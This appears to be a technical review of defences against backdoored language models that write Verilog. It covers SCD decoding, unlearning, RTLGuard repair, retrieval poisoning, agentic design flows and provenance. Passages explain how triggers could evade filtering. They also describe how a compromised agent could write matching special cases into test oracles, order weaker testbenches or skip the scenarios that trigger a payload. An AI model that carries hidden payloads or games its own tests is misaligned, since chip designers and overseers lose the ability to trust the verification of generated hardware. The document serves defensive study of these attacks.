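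### The claimed limit on a trigger's influence

Yang and colleagues also claim that SCD sets a limit on what any trigger can achieve, provided that the trigger is in non-functional wording. Suppose a trigger raises a payload token's score by Δ. After SCD, the remaining shift is Δ exp(−βD). They assume that D is about equal to Δ, which gives

f(Δ) = Δ exp(−βΔ)

The derivative of f(Δ) = Δ exp(−βΔ) is exp(−βΔ)(1 − βΔ), which is zero at Δ = 1/β. The maximum of f is therefore 1/(βe), or about 0.245 at β = 1.5. Adding 0.245 to a token's score multiplies its odds against any other token by only 1.28. A trigger strong enough to push Δ above 1/β would have less effect, because the exponential factor would shrink faster than Δ grew.

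The calculus is correct, but the assumption that D equals Δ is not true in general. D is an average over the whole vocabulary, so it equals Δ only if a typical token's score changes by about that much. To write a payload, a backdoor may need to raise the score of just one token at a time. If a trigger adds 10 to one token's score in a vocabulary of 32,000 and leaves the rest unchanged, then

D = 10/√32,000 ≈ 0.056

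The factor is exp(−1.5 × 0.056), or 0.92, which leaves a shift of about 9.2. That is almost 40 times the claimed maximum, and it multiplies the token's odds by nearly 10,000. For a shift on a single token, the correct maximum is √V/(βe), about 44 in this example, which is too high to offer any protection.

The published results also fit poorly with the bound. At β = 1, the bound would limit the shift to 0.37, yet Qwen wrote the payload for 45.51% of the VerilogEval prompts containing "cf". A shift that small could explain that rate only if, without the trigger, the payload was almost as likely as sound code for nearly half of the prompts. Training on clean examples should prevent that.

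The bound's failure does not affect the measured ASRs. SCD probably worked so well because D was much larger than in the single-token example. Shortening a prompt can make D large by slightly changing thousands of scores, including those of tokens with no chance of being chosen. Even adding the same amount to every score would raise D, though it would not change any probabilities. DeepSeek-Coder's ASR of zero at β = 0.5 is consistent with large values of D, but Yang and colleagues do not report D for triggered or clean prompts. If D was large for both, SCD mostly followed the short prompt whether or not the trigger was present.

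An attacker who supplies the finished model could exploit this by measuring D during training and penalising the model whenever the trigger changed more scores than necessary. An attacker who only poisons data has no direct way to do this.

### Triggers that SCD would keep

An attacker who expects SCD can also choose a trigger that the extractor is supposed to keep. Yang and colleagues discuss two kinds but tested neither. The first is a functional trigger, as described earlier, such as a request for a debug port. The second uses phrases that were common among the functional requirements in the extractor's training data.

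If a trigger survived extraction, both prompts would contain it, so both score vectors would favour the payload. According to the formula, D would then be small, and SCD would reproduce the model's ordinary output, including the payload. Raising β would not help, because the short prompt would also contain the trigger.

Two of the cues that Mankali and colleagues used in RTL-Breaker, the signal name "writefifo" and the clock keyword "negedge", would probably survive extraction, and the module header can also contain signal names. A module name containing "robust" would reach the model through the header too. Yang and colleagues assume that the header is free of tampering, because changing it would break the testbench, but the attacker doesn't need to change it if the engineer was already going to use that name. Mankali and colleagues released their poisoned data, so researchers could test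 SCD against these cues fairly easily.

To test the limits of filtering, Yang and colleagues also replaced the short prompt with one that contained only the module header. At β = 1.5, Qwen's ASR on VerilogEval fell to 0%, but its pass@1 also fell, from 45.94% to 17.10%. The header often gives too little information about what the circuit should do. For example, an adder and a multiplier can have identical inputs and outputs. They claim that no trigger can survive this filtering because the model no longer uses the engineer's text. That is true of the three triggers they tested, but a trigger in a signal name would remain in the header.

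Yang and colleagues measured the ASRs with a narrow test, counting an attack as successful if the code contained the known pattern of the covert register. They acknowledge that their detector may miss other Trojans. If SCD disrupted the payload partway through, leaving altered but still unwanted logic, the test could count this as a success for the defence. SCD might also perform differently against payloads that fit a particular circuit. A slow adder, for example, differs from a fast one in many small choices spread through the code, so SCD would have to steer the model correctly many times.

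No later paper appears to have tested SCD. Rezakhani and colleagues used more varied payloads and a language model as the judge in their August 2026 RTLGuard experiments. Including SCD would have given it a useful second test, but they compared RTLGuard only with methods for repairing a model.

### Related defences tested on other models

Several defences for general language models also compare two predictions. CleanGen compares the suspect model's predictions with those of a clean reference model during generation, so it does not depend on separating a trigger from the rest of the prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested CleanGen against four backdoors in Llama-2-7b-chat. The average ASR fell from 82.36% to 39.29%. Against three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ASR with CleanGen was still between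 48.89% and 64.17%. These attacks differ from those on Verilog models, but the results are a reason to test SCD independently before relying on its developers' figures.

*Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) describes Decayed Contrastive Decoding, which compares the scores from a model's last layer with those from its middle layers, on the theory that a backdoor has most of its effect in the later layers. It needs no second model, and it could in principle work against a functional trigger because it does not alter the prompt. However, it requires access to the model's internal layers, and some of the backdoors described earlier depended on weights in the middle layers or throughout the model.

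*SpecGuard* (2026) checks for signs of a backdoor during speculative decoding, which many servers already use to save time. In this process, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. SpecGuard monitors these decisions, which adds almost no computation. It only raises an alarm, so an engineer would still have to decide what to do with the code. It also seems to need a draft model without the same backdoor, which a customer could not assume if both models came from one supplier.

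BEAT, the method in *Probe before You Talk* (2025), works without token scores. It sends test queries to the model and checks whether the user's prompt changes the responses suspiciously. In tests on backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, it detected word, phrase and longer triggers with an AUROC above 0.99. A Verilog backdoor does not produce such a clear change from refusal to compliance, so BEAT would need a different test to detect it.

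Users can also change how randomly a model chooses tokens by adjusting its temperature, a setting that some hosted services offer. At temperature 0, the model always takes the token with the highest score, and at higher temperatures it sometimes takes others. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) studied models that describe code in English, with 0.05% of their training data poisoned. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1.2 reduced the ASR for every model and trigger type. Higher temperatures probably help only against weak backdoors. If the payload token scores 2 points more than the only alternative, its probability falls from 100% at temperature 0 to 88% at temperature 1, but with a 10-point lead it stays above 99.99%. Raising the temperature would also make ordinary mistakes in the Verilog more likely.

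## Repairing a model that has already been poisoned

Blocking a trigger leaves the backdoor in the model's weights, where another request could still activate it. A company that depends on a suspect model may therefore want to repair the model itself. It could retrain the model from scratch on clean data, fine-tune it on clean data, make it unlearn the poisoned examples, or use a clean "teacher" model to correct it.

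### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Poisoned examples | Trigger | Clean pairs | Suspect model's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | Not needed if all the new data is trusted | Not needed | A full training set | Not needed |
| Further training on clean data | Not needed | Not needed | A few thousand | Needed |
| Unlearning | Needed | Not needed separately | Usually needed, to protect other abilities | Needed |
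| Teacher-guided repair | Not needed | Not needed | A few thousand, plus a clean teacher | Needed |

Retraining without the poisoned data is the most certain remedy, because a model cannot learn a backdoor from data it is not trained on. The computation required depends on how much of the training the developer has to repeat. *When Forgetting Builds Reliability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts training Llama 3.1-8B from scratch at about 1.46 million processor-hours on H100s. If the poison entered during hardware fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the general checkpoint and repeat only that stage. For CodeV-R1, this stage took 624 processor-hours, less than a two-thousandth of the Llama figure.

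Clean data is harder to get. A developer who reuses the old dataset must first find the poisoned pairs in it, and the screening methods for RTL are weak.

The other three remedies change the suspect model, so a company that only sends prompts to a hosted service cannot use them.

### Unlearning the poisoned examples

Unlearning tries to reverse the effect of chosen training examples. Its usual objective is to minimise

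L_retain − λ L_forget

where L_retain is the loss on examples the model should keep, L_forget is the loss on examples it should forget, and λ sets how aggressively it forgets. The simplest method, gradient ascent, only raises the loss on the examples to forget. That loss can grow without limit, so the method has no natural stopping point and can destroy related abilities along the way.

In *SALAD*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods on language models for hardware design. For the malicious-code case, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on the RTLCoder data plus 835 designs with payloads from RTL-Breaker, about 3% of the total. They then ran each method for up to three passes to make the model forget those designs.

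Gradient ascent and gradient difference raise the model's loss on the unwanted designs, and gradient difference also keeps the loss low on clean data. Preference optimisation (PO) trains the model towards alternative answers. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) and SimNPO, a simpler version, train the model away from the recorded answers. RMU pushes the model's internal representations of the unwanted designs towards random vectors.

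To measure forgetting, Wang and colleagues gave the model the original requests and calculated how much of each malicious design it reproduced in the same order. The table also gives pass@1 scores on VerilogEval for a different model, trained on problems from the RTLLM benchmark instead of malicious code. Wang and colleagues do not say whether these scores are percentages or numbers of problems.

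| Model or method | Overlap with the malicious designs | Pass@1 after one, two and three passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 94.3% | 43 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 48, 3, 0 |
| Gradient difference | 2.8% | 43, 29, 14 |
| PO | 3.4% | 45, 37, 23 |
| RMU | 8.5% | 31, 39, 35 |
| NPO | 42.8% | 46, 41, 33 |
| SimNPO | 67.5% | 35, 37, 32 |
| Clean model, for comparison | 74.3% | 38 |

A well-repaired model should have an overlap of about 74% with the malicious designs, because the clean model had an overlap of 74.3% without ever training on them. Most of each design is ordinary Verilog, and a clean model writes much of the same code when it gets the same request. An overlap of 2.8% probably means that the repaired model can no longer write either the circuit or the payload.

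Wang and colleagues call gradient ascent and gradient difference the best choices for fully erasing malicious code, but later acknowledge that both methods move the model far from a clean one and worsen the Verilog it writes. The version they found closest to a clean model was the one produced by one pass of SimNPO, with an overlap of 72.5%.

Even an overlap close to the clean model's does not show that the payload is gone. A two-line payload in a 110-line module makes up about 2% of the code, so a model could keep it and lose a few harmless lines instead. The experiment has no attack success rate (ASR), which would have directly measured whether the attack still works.

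Liang and colleagues tried to reduce the damage to ordinary performance. When a model forgets a whole design, it also becomes less likely to write the keywords that every Verilog design needs. Their method leaves these keywords out of the loss and stops training on an example once its loss is high enough. They fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on 1,000 RTLCoder pairs and then trained it to forget 300 of them. Pass@1 on their own test set fell from 49% to 44%, compared with 3% after gradient ascent and 1% after SimNPO. On VerilogEval, pass@1 fell from 30% to 28% with their method.

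The 300 pairs were ordinary ones, so the experiment does not show whether the method removes poison. The method's stopping rule could be a weakness, because it depends on the average loss over all the tokens that count. With the published settings, training on an example stops when this average passes about 0.24, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 79%. A poisoned design could reach that average through higher loss on its harmless parts while the payload stayed likely. But users can mark passages to leave alone, so a defender who knew which lines were the payload could protect everything else, though nobody appears to have tried this.

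Unlearning requires the poisoned examples, which a customer does not have. A developer who has them can usually delete them from the training data and repeat the fine-tuning, which gives a more certain result. Unlearning makes more sense when the poison entered during pretraining, or when the developer no longer has the rest of the training data.

### How RTLGuard repairs a model

RTLGuard, which Rezakhani and colleagues released in August 2026, needs neither the poisoned examples nor the trigger. It has five steps:

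1. The defender collects trusted pairs of specifications and RTL. The experiments used 5,000 from OriGen.
2. The defender fine-tunes a clean model on these pairs to make the teacher, then freezes its weights. The teachers were Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 or 7 billion weights.
3. The defender attaches a new LoRA adapter to the suspect model, called the student, and leaves the student's existing weights fixed.
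4. Both models process the same trusted pairs, and training adjusts the adapter to make the student behave more like the teacher. This takes one pass through the data.
5. The defender discards the teacher and uses the student with its new adapter.

"Trusted" data here means data free of deliberate poison, though it may still contain mistakes. Only about half of the OriGen pairs in the audit described earlier passed their tests.

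Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = α L_CE + β L_KD + γ L_FA

with α = 1, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.03. All three apply only to the code, not to the specification.

The first term, L_CE, is cross-entropy, the same loss as in ordinary fine-tuning. It makes the trusted code more likely.

The second term is knowledge distillation, which makes the student's probabilities match the teacher's:

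L_KD = (τ²/|R|) Σ KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

The sum runs over the positions R in the code. At each position, p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for every possible next token. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and increases as they differ more. Cross-entropy uses only the token in the trusted code, whereas distillation also uses the teacher's estimates for all the alternatives.

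The model divides the scores by the temperature τ, which is 2 here, before turning them into probabilities. If the only two tokens score 6 and 2, their probabilities are normally 98% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they become 88% and 12%, so the student learns more about the token the teacher ranks second.

The third term aligns the models' internal representations:

L_FA = (1/|R|) Σ ‖h_S − W h_T‖²

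Here h_S and h_T are the last-layer vectors of the student and the teacher. They can have different lengths, so a matrix W, also learned during training, converts one to the other. This term encourages the student to represent the code as the teacher does, as well as to choose the same tokens.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already used a very similar combination on general language models. Their paper, *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, uses the same three kinds of loss, along with a small clean teacher and an adapter on the poisoned student.

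### What the repair achieved

Rezakhani and colleagues tested RTLGuard on the four models they had fine-tuned on mostly Trojan samples. They measured pass@1 on VerilogEval and the ASR on 100 prompts from OriGen. Each cell after the first two columns gives pass@1 and then the ASR:

| Suspect model | Pass@1 before poisoning | Poisoned | Clean training alone | 1.5B teacher | 3B teacher | 7B teacher |
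| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.05% | 19.23%, 91% | 31.41%, 30% | 36.35%, 32% | 39.10%, 26% | 45.51%, 16% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 41.67% | 17.94%, 94% | 36.53%, 24% | 35.25%, 20% | 43.58%, 18% | None given |
| CodeLlama-13B | 35.89% | 21.15%, 93% | 28.84%, 29% | 37.82%, 23% | 40.38%, 18% | None given |
| CodeV-R1 | 57.05% | 29.48%, 68% | None given | 20.51%, 20% | 31.41%, 16% | None given |

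Most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR) came from clean training. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, clean training cut the ASR from 91% to 30%, and the teacher's guidance cut it further to 16%. The smallest teacher did not improve this model's security, with an ASR of 32% compared with 30% without a teacher.

The teacher had a clearer effect on code quality. With the 7B teacher, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 71 of VerilogEval's 156 problems, compared with 49 after clean training alone. Distillation accounted for 13 of the extra 22 problems and alignment for the other 9. Alignment reduced the attack success rate only from 19% to 16%.

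The type of adapter also affected the results. With DoRA, a variant of LoRA, the same model had an ASR of 9% and a pass@1 of 47.43%.

Rezakhani and colleagues compared RTLGuard with two older methods, which they adapted to Verilog. The first was *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), which was developed for image classifiers. In the original version, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data, then trains the suspect model to match the copy's attention maps, which show where in an image the middle layers respond most strongly. Over six attacks, this cut the average attack success rate from 99% to 7%, compared with 37% for fine-tuning alone.

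The second was Selective Amnesia, a 2023 method for suppressing a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were:

| Method | Pass@1 | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 44.23% | 24% |
| Selective Amnesia | 29.49% | 22% |
| RTLGuard | 45.51% | 16% |

The model repaired with RTLGuard solves two more VerilogEval problems than the one repaired with Neural Attention Distillation, and eight fewer attack prompts succeed against it. With 100 prompts, an ASR of 16% is consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 24%, so the ranking of the three methods by ASR is uncertain. The gap in pass@1 is much larger for Selective Amnesia, which is behind by 25 problems.

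For CodeV-R1, the best repair removed most of the Trojans but recovered only three of the 43 problems lost to poisoning. With the 1.5B teacher, the model solved only 32 problems, 14 fewer than before the repair. A student trained to copy a weaker teacher can lose skills the teacher never had. The trusted pairs also contained no reasoning, so they could not restore the reasoning that CodeV-R1 originally produced before writing code.

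This result matters because a company would want to save a model like CodeV-R1. An unpoisoned copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the general model CodeV-R1's developers started from, solved 50 problems without any hardware fine-tuning. A company would do at least as well by downloading that model instead of repairing CodeV-R1.

Rezakhani and colleagues got their best result by repairing Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with a clean teacher of the same size, which they had already fine-tuned on the trusted pairs. A company with such a teacher could use it and discard the suspect model. The paper gives no scores for the teachers, so it is unclear whether the repaired student was any better. Repair is worthwhile only if the suspect model has useful skills that the company cannot get from a clean one, and CodeV-R1 was the only clear example in the tests.

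CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder split text into different tokens, so a defender must convert between them before comparing their probabilities position by position. The description of RTLGuard does not include a conversion, so it is unclear how the method compares probabilities for CodeLlama. The CodeLlama results are also the only real test of a teacher from another model family, because CodeV-R1, which the paper counts as a second, is a Qwen model.

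### Whether the repaired models had a backdoor

The RTLGuard paper describes an attacker who uses prompt triggers, but it does not identify any trigger in the experiments. Rezakhani and colleagues had a language model add Trojans that activate under "rare trigger conditions", which are conditions inside the circuit. They do not mention adding a word, phrase or other cue to the specifications.

With no cue, the model cannot learn when to write a Trojan. Trojans made up 80% of the training examples, so the loss is lowest if the model gives the malicious version a probability of about 0.8 for every request. In the tests, the models always output the most likely token, which would push the rate of Trojans above 80%. The measured rates of 91% to 94% for three of the four models fit this explanation.

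In a second test, the poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B again had an ASR of 91% on 100 randomly chosen prompts from another dataset, RTL++. If ordinary prompts produce Trojans that often, the model is generally corrupted. But the paper gives all four models exactly the same poisoned ASRs on RTL++ as on OriGen. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so the RTL++ figures may be copies of the OriGen ones.

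The ASRs also depend on the judge, the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The researchers checked it for one setting, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with the 7B teacher, and report that a second judge, DeepSeek-Coder, also gave an ASR of 12%. That figure matches the result on RTL++, but the main OriGen results give 16%. Two judges can also produce the same ASR while flagging different designs.

Running the judge on designs from the original, unpoisoned models would have been more useful. If it flagged 10% of those, most of the 16% of designs still flagged after repair could be false alarms. Most of the designs still flagged belonged to the changed-function class, where false alarms are most likely.

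### Why a rare backdoor can survive

Clean training works well against general corruption because it acts on the same requests that produce the bad code. In the idealised example from the section on weights, an ordinary request is the vector c, and the trigger adds a component t at right angles to it. If the model writes payloads in response to c, every clean example corrects it. But clean examples contain no t, so they don't affect a payload that depends only on t. A model with such a payload already writes sound code for c, so there is also little error to correct.

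The same reasoning applies to distillation. A backdoored student may already agree with the teacher when the trigger is absent, so training on clean pairs will not reveal where they differ.

Tests with real triggers support this. Zhao and colleagues poisoned three language models with about seven or eight billion weights each, so that the rare characters "mn" controlled how they judged the sentiment of film reviews. After training on clean data with a LoRA adapter, the attack still worked 93% to nearly 100% of the time, and 95.62% of the time in a summary-writing test. The much larger fall in the RTLGuard experiment, from 91% to 30%, is further evidence that those models did not depend on a rare trigger.

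In tests by Zhao and colleagues, teacher guidance reduced the ASR to between 2% and 7% for film reviews and to 0.19% for summaries. Aligning the model's internal representations mattered more than distillation. Against another trigger, a whole sentence, distillation without alignment left the ASR between 69% and 91%, while alignment without distillation left it between 5% and 33%. Alignment may reorganise how the model represents all text, which could disturb the backdoor even though no clean example contains the trigger. RTLGuard might therefore work against a rare trigger too, but its experiments do not test this.

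Clean training sometimes removes a rare backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that it cut a simple backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, although backdoors designed to persist survived. Zhao and colleagues found an ASR of 98.68% after clean training in a Qwen model of the same size, so the result evidently depends on how the defender trains. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies backdoors designed to survive both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in software-engineering agents.

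A model's normal accuracy does not show whether the repair has worked. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that still leaked its hidden instructions about 40% of the time after training on an unrelated task. Its accuracy on that task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor.

A defender who does not know the trigger can also add a second backdoor and then remove it, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on Qwen3-8B models that use software tools. Across 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased the original in about 56%. In other cases the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's behaviour instead.

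Removing the second backdoor then eliminated most of the backdoors that remained. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 tests, but the middle layers of one repaired model still contained traces of the original trigger. The researchers could check whether the original trigger still worked because they knew what it was, which a company repairing an unknown backdoor could not do.

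For Verilog, researchers could apply RTLGuard to the models that Yang and colleagues trained with the trigger word "security". They would need to measure the attack success rate with and without the trigger, before and after the repair.

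## Protecting an automated design pipeline as a whole

Chip designers now connect language models to design tools so the models can write RTL, test it and revise it with little human help. A poisoned model in this flow can affect the tests and tool scripts as well as the circuit. An attacker can also target the documents the models read during the design process. Generated designs can carry a payload into the training data of later models.

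### What an automated flow does

Yin, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow*, describe a flow that turns a block diagram and a written specification into tested RTL. It divides the work among agents, which are language models with set tasks:

1. One agent lists the modules and the connections between them.
2. Another describes what each module does and writes a software function that calculates its correct outputs.
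3. A third writes the RTL for each module.
4. An ordinary program builds a testbench from the description, feeds random inputs to the RTL and the software function, and compares the outputs.
5. If the outputs differ, further agents choose internal signals to record, diagnose the fault and edit the RTL.

Once all the modules pass, the flow joins them and tests the whole design in the same way. With GPT-5.4, it completed all seven designs in a case study, including a processor. The designs averaged 780 lines of RTL and took about 800 seconds each. Yin and colleagues confirmed the results with golden testbenches they wrote by hand, which the flow does not need.

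Other systems also handle layout. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, report that their agent turned a 219-word requirements document into a processor layout in 12 hours. In *OpenLayout* (2026), an agent writes and runs scripts in Tcl, a language engineers use to control chip-design tools.

Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) describes commercial agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the three largest suppliers of chip-design software, in which established tools check the model's proposals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, people control the approval steps in the Synopsys product, but customers can choose open-source or fine-tuned models. A customer could therefore connect a poisoned model to an otherwise trustworthy flow.

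### One model behind both the design and its tests

In the flow that Yin and colleagues describe, a program builds the testbench, but a language model writes the function that computes the expected outputs. Random testing would normally expose a payload with an 8-bit activation condition quickly, but it can't if the function contains the same special case as the RTL, because their outputs will always agree.

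An attacker who only poisons pairs of specifications and RTL would probably not achieve this. The model would learn to put the payload in Verilog but not to add a matching special case to a software function. The test would then expose the payload if it activated, and the repair agents might remove it. A supplier who trains the whole model poses a greater risk because they can teach it to insert both the payload and the matching special case.

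Some flows also let a model decide whether the test is at fault when a design fails. Yin and colleagues point out that the judge agent in MAGE, an earlier system, can respond to a failure by ordering a new testbench, which could weaken the test until faulty code passes. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes agents that choose which scenarios to test and which tool output to inspect. A compromised agent could avoid testing the scenario that activates its payload.

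The evidence from hardware concerns accidental errors rather than poisoning. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 115 systems, warns that a model that misreads a specification can make the same omission in the design and its checks. Of the 63 systems that start from human-written material, 52 have reported results from some kind of checker, but only two are reported to receive an explicit reference to check against. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) cites a finding that 44.2% of generated designs that passed their testbenches failed formal equivalence checking, so generated tests evidently miss many errors even without an attack.

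Running agents on different models offers more protection than only separating their conversations. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) gives its RTL and testbench agents separate conversations because mixing the two tasks makes both results worse. This may also keep a trigger in one conversation from reaching the other, but two agents built on one model still share any backdoor in it. In some of the work for *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a GPT model or Claude Opus 5.5 coordinated and reviewed the design while a Qwen model implemented it. With this setup, malicious code from a backdoored Qwen model would have to pass review by a model with different weights.

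Tool scripts need the same separation. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) includes 22 tasks in which a model writes scripts for equivalence checking between RTL and a netlist. A bad script could leave part of the circuit out of the comparison, and the tool would correctly report that everything it compared matched. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) lists script injection and malicious rule decks among the threats to automated flows. Rule decks are the files that define which layouts a factory can make.

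### Poisoned documents in a retrieval store

Many language-model systems look up documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Verification, Testing, and Design*, by Jha, Hassan and colleagues, explains how this works in chip design. The system splits manuals, specifications and code into short passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector. When an engineer makes a request, the system compares vectors to find relevant passages and adds them to the prompt.

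*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) notes that an attacker who adds documents to the store changes neither the language model nor the search component, so defences have to work at the retrieval stage. A poisoned document needs text that makes it look relevant to the target request and content that the model will repeat. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) cites an earlier finding that five such documents could change the answers of an undefended question-answering system more than 90% of the time. *ChipCraftBrain* gives its strongest agent 15 passages, so five planted ones could make up a third of them.

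A retrieved passage could contain the payload, as an example circuit for a clean model to copy. It could also contain the prompt trigger for a model that already has a backdoor. The engineer would then not have to type the trigger, which would remove one of the main limits on triggers. Even a meaningless token such as "cf" could work. Paraphrasing the engineer's request would not help unless the defender also paraphrased the retrieved passages.

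The attack has been tried on software but apparently not on hardware tasks. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026) studies poisoned stores for software generation and describes earlier work in which planting known vulnerable code substantially increased the share of generated programs that were vulnerable. Verilog models can presumably copy examples too, but nobody has measured how often they would copy a working payload. Exposure also seems limited so far, since only two of the 33 systems in Liu and colleagues' survey that write hardware code from human-written specifications are reported to use retrieved material.

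A poisoned document in a retrieval store is easier to remove than poison in a model's weights, because the company can delete the document without retraining the model. It has to find the document first, so it should log which passages went into each prompt. *TriShieldRAG* proposes screening when documents enter the store, when the system retrieves them and when the model answers.

### Generated RTL in later training sets

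Some generated designs will end up in public repositories, where developers collect training data, so code can pass from a repository to a model and back again. Krishna and colleagues, for example, say they will publish their processor's RTL. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) mentions the suggestion that the models the agent used may already have been trained on open processors of the same type.

A backdoor could spread this way, though it would need favourable conditions. Suppose that 1% of the requests to a poisoned model contain the trigger and that the attack works on 89% of them. About 0.89% of the model's designs would then contain the payload. If the model's designs made up a fifth of a new dataset of 87,000 pairs, the size of CodeV-R1's, the dataset would contain about 155 payloads. That is more than the 120 poisoned pairs that produced an attack success rate (ASR) of about 46% in the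 experiments described earlier.

However, those 120 pairs all included the trigger. Public code rarely comes with the original request, and if a developer has another model write a new description, that description will probably omit a trigger word such as "secure". The payload would then be a rare fault with no trigger. A trigger in a signal or module name is more likely to survive because it is part of the code.

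Most research on recycled data is about model collapse, a different problem in which models trained repeatedly on generated data become less accurate and less varied. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found a clear decline over ten generations of a model, each trained on the previous generation's output. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) retrained a small text model in a similar loop. With no real text, the variety of its output fell almost to zero, but a modest share of real text in each round kept it stable.

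*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reviews earlier research in which rare events disappeared from the output. An unusual but valid circuit style or a rare backdoor could disappear in the same way, though no published work appears to have tested either on RTL. Developers also cannot easily tell how much of an unlabelled dataset is generated, and according to *SynthSentry* (2026), earlier studies of collapse provide no procedure for determining this. A company can at least label its own generated RTL and keep it out of training data until someone has checked it.

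### Records, hashes and signatures

A provenance record lists where a file came from and what has happened to it since. For a Verilog model, it should cover the datasets, the filters, the starting checkpoint, any adapters and the quantisation settings. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends tracking the origins and transformations of data with tools such as CycloneDX, which can inventory a system's components. It also recommends vetting data suppliers and using version control to detect changes to datasets.

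Version control lets a developer pin a dataset, or name one exact version instead of using whichever is newest. A hash can identify that version. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single character almost certainly produces a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same number. After downloading the file, the developer calculates its hash and compares it with the published value.

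This comparison is useless if an attacker can replace both the file and the published hash. A digital signature addresses that problem. The supplier signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed that exact file. Customers should check the signature before loading a checkpoint or adapter because, according to OWASP, some model files can run harmful code when loaded.

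A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since the supplier signed it, but not that the file was clean at that time. Suppose an attacker gets 120 poisoned pairs into a dataset, and an honest developer trains a model on it and signs the checkpoint. The customer's check succeeds because the poisoned checkpoint is exactly the file that the developer signed. Other attacks can also leave the signature valid:

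| Event | Does the signature check fail? |
| --- | --- |
| Someone poisons a dataset before its owner signs it | No |
| Someone alters a copy of the dataset afterwards | Yes |
| A supplier plants a backdoor and then signs the checkpoint | No |
| Someone replaces a signed checkpoint on a download site | Yes, unless they have the signing key |
| A customer combines two signed adapters that are harmful only together | No |
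| Someone flips bits in memory after the model has loaded | No |

Quantising a model creates a new file, so a company needs to record and sign the compressed version separately.

Records are most useful after someone discovers poison. If a developer finds it in one version of a dataset, the records show which checkpoints used that version and which designs those checkpoints generated. *OpenLayout* keeps the scripts, logs and layout snapshots from each stage for this kind of tracing. This may be unusual. The survey by Liu and colleagues covers 33 systems that generate hardware code from human-written specifications, and only three of them are reported to produce records such as logs. Youngman and colleagues ranked published systems and found that the systems' autonomy was growing faster than people's ability to trace their decisions.

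### Who can apply each defence

A company's options depend on what it controls. In this table, the dataset owner trains its own model, the buyer runs a checkpoint from someone else, and the hosted user only sends prompts to a service:

| Defence | Dataset owner | Buyer of a checkpoint | User of a hosted model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screen the training data | Yes | Only if the supplier shares it | No |
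| Pin and sign dataset versions | Yes | Can ask for the records | Can ask for the records |
| Check the signature on a checkpoint or adapter | Yes, for the starting checkpoint | Yes, if the supplier signed it | No |
| Retrain without the poisoned data | Yes | Only with its own training data | No |
| Repair the weights with RTLGuard | Yes | Yes, with trusted pairs and a clean teacher | No |
| Use Semantic Consensus Decoding (SCD) | Yes | Yes | Rarely, because it needs complete token scores |
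| Paraphrase prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Screen its own retrieval store | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check the RTL independently | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Users of a hosted model have the fewest options and depend most on checking the finished RTL. A contract could require the supplier to disclose its data sources and announce model changes, but users would still have to trust the supplier's answers.

### Whether two defences multiply

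If two defences worked independently, each would let through the same share of attacks whether or not the other was present. With an ASR of A₀ for no defence and A₁ and A₂ for each defence alone, the ASR for both would be

A₀ × (A₁/A₀) × (A₂/A₀)

The SafeTune experiments allow a rough test of this, because Rezakhani and colleagues measured filtering and paraphrasing separately and together. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the formula gives 94 × (91/94) × (37/94), or about 36%, close to the observed 33%. For CodeLlama-13B, it gives about 39%, compared with the observed 37%.

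This agreement is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because filtering did so little on its own that the prediction is almost the same as the figure for paraphrasing alone. For Qwen, replacing the overall paraphrasing figure with the average over the five kinds of design raises the prediction to about 39%.

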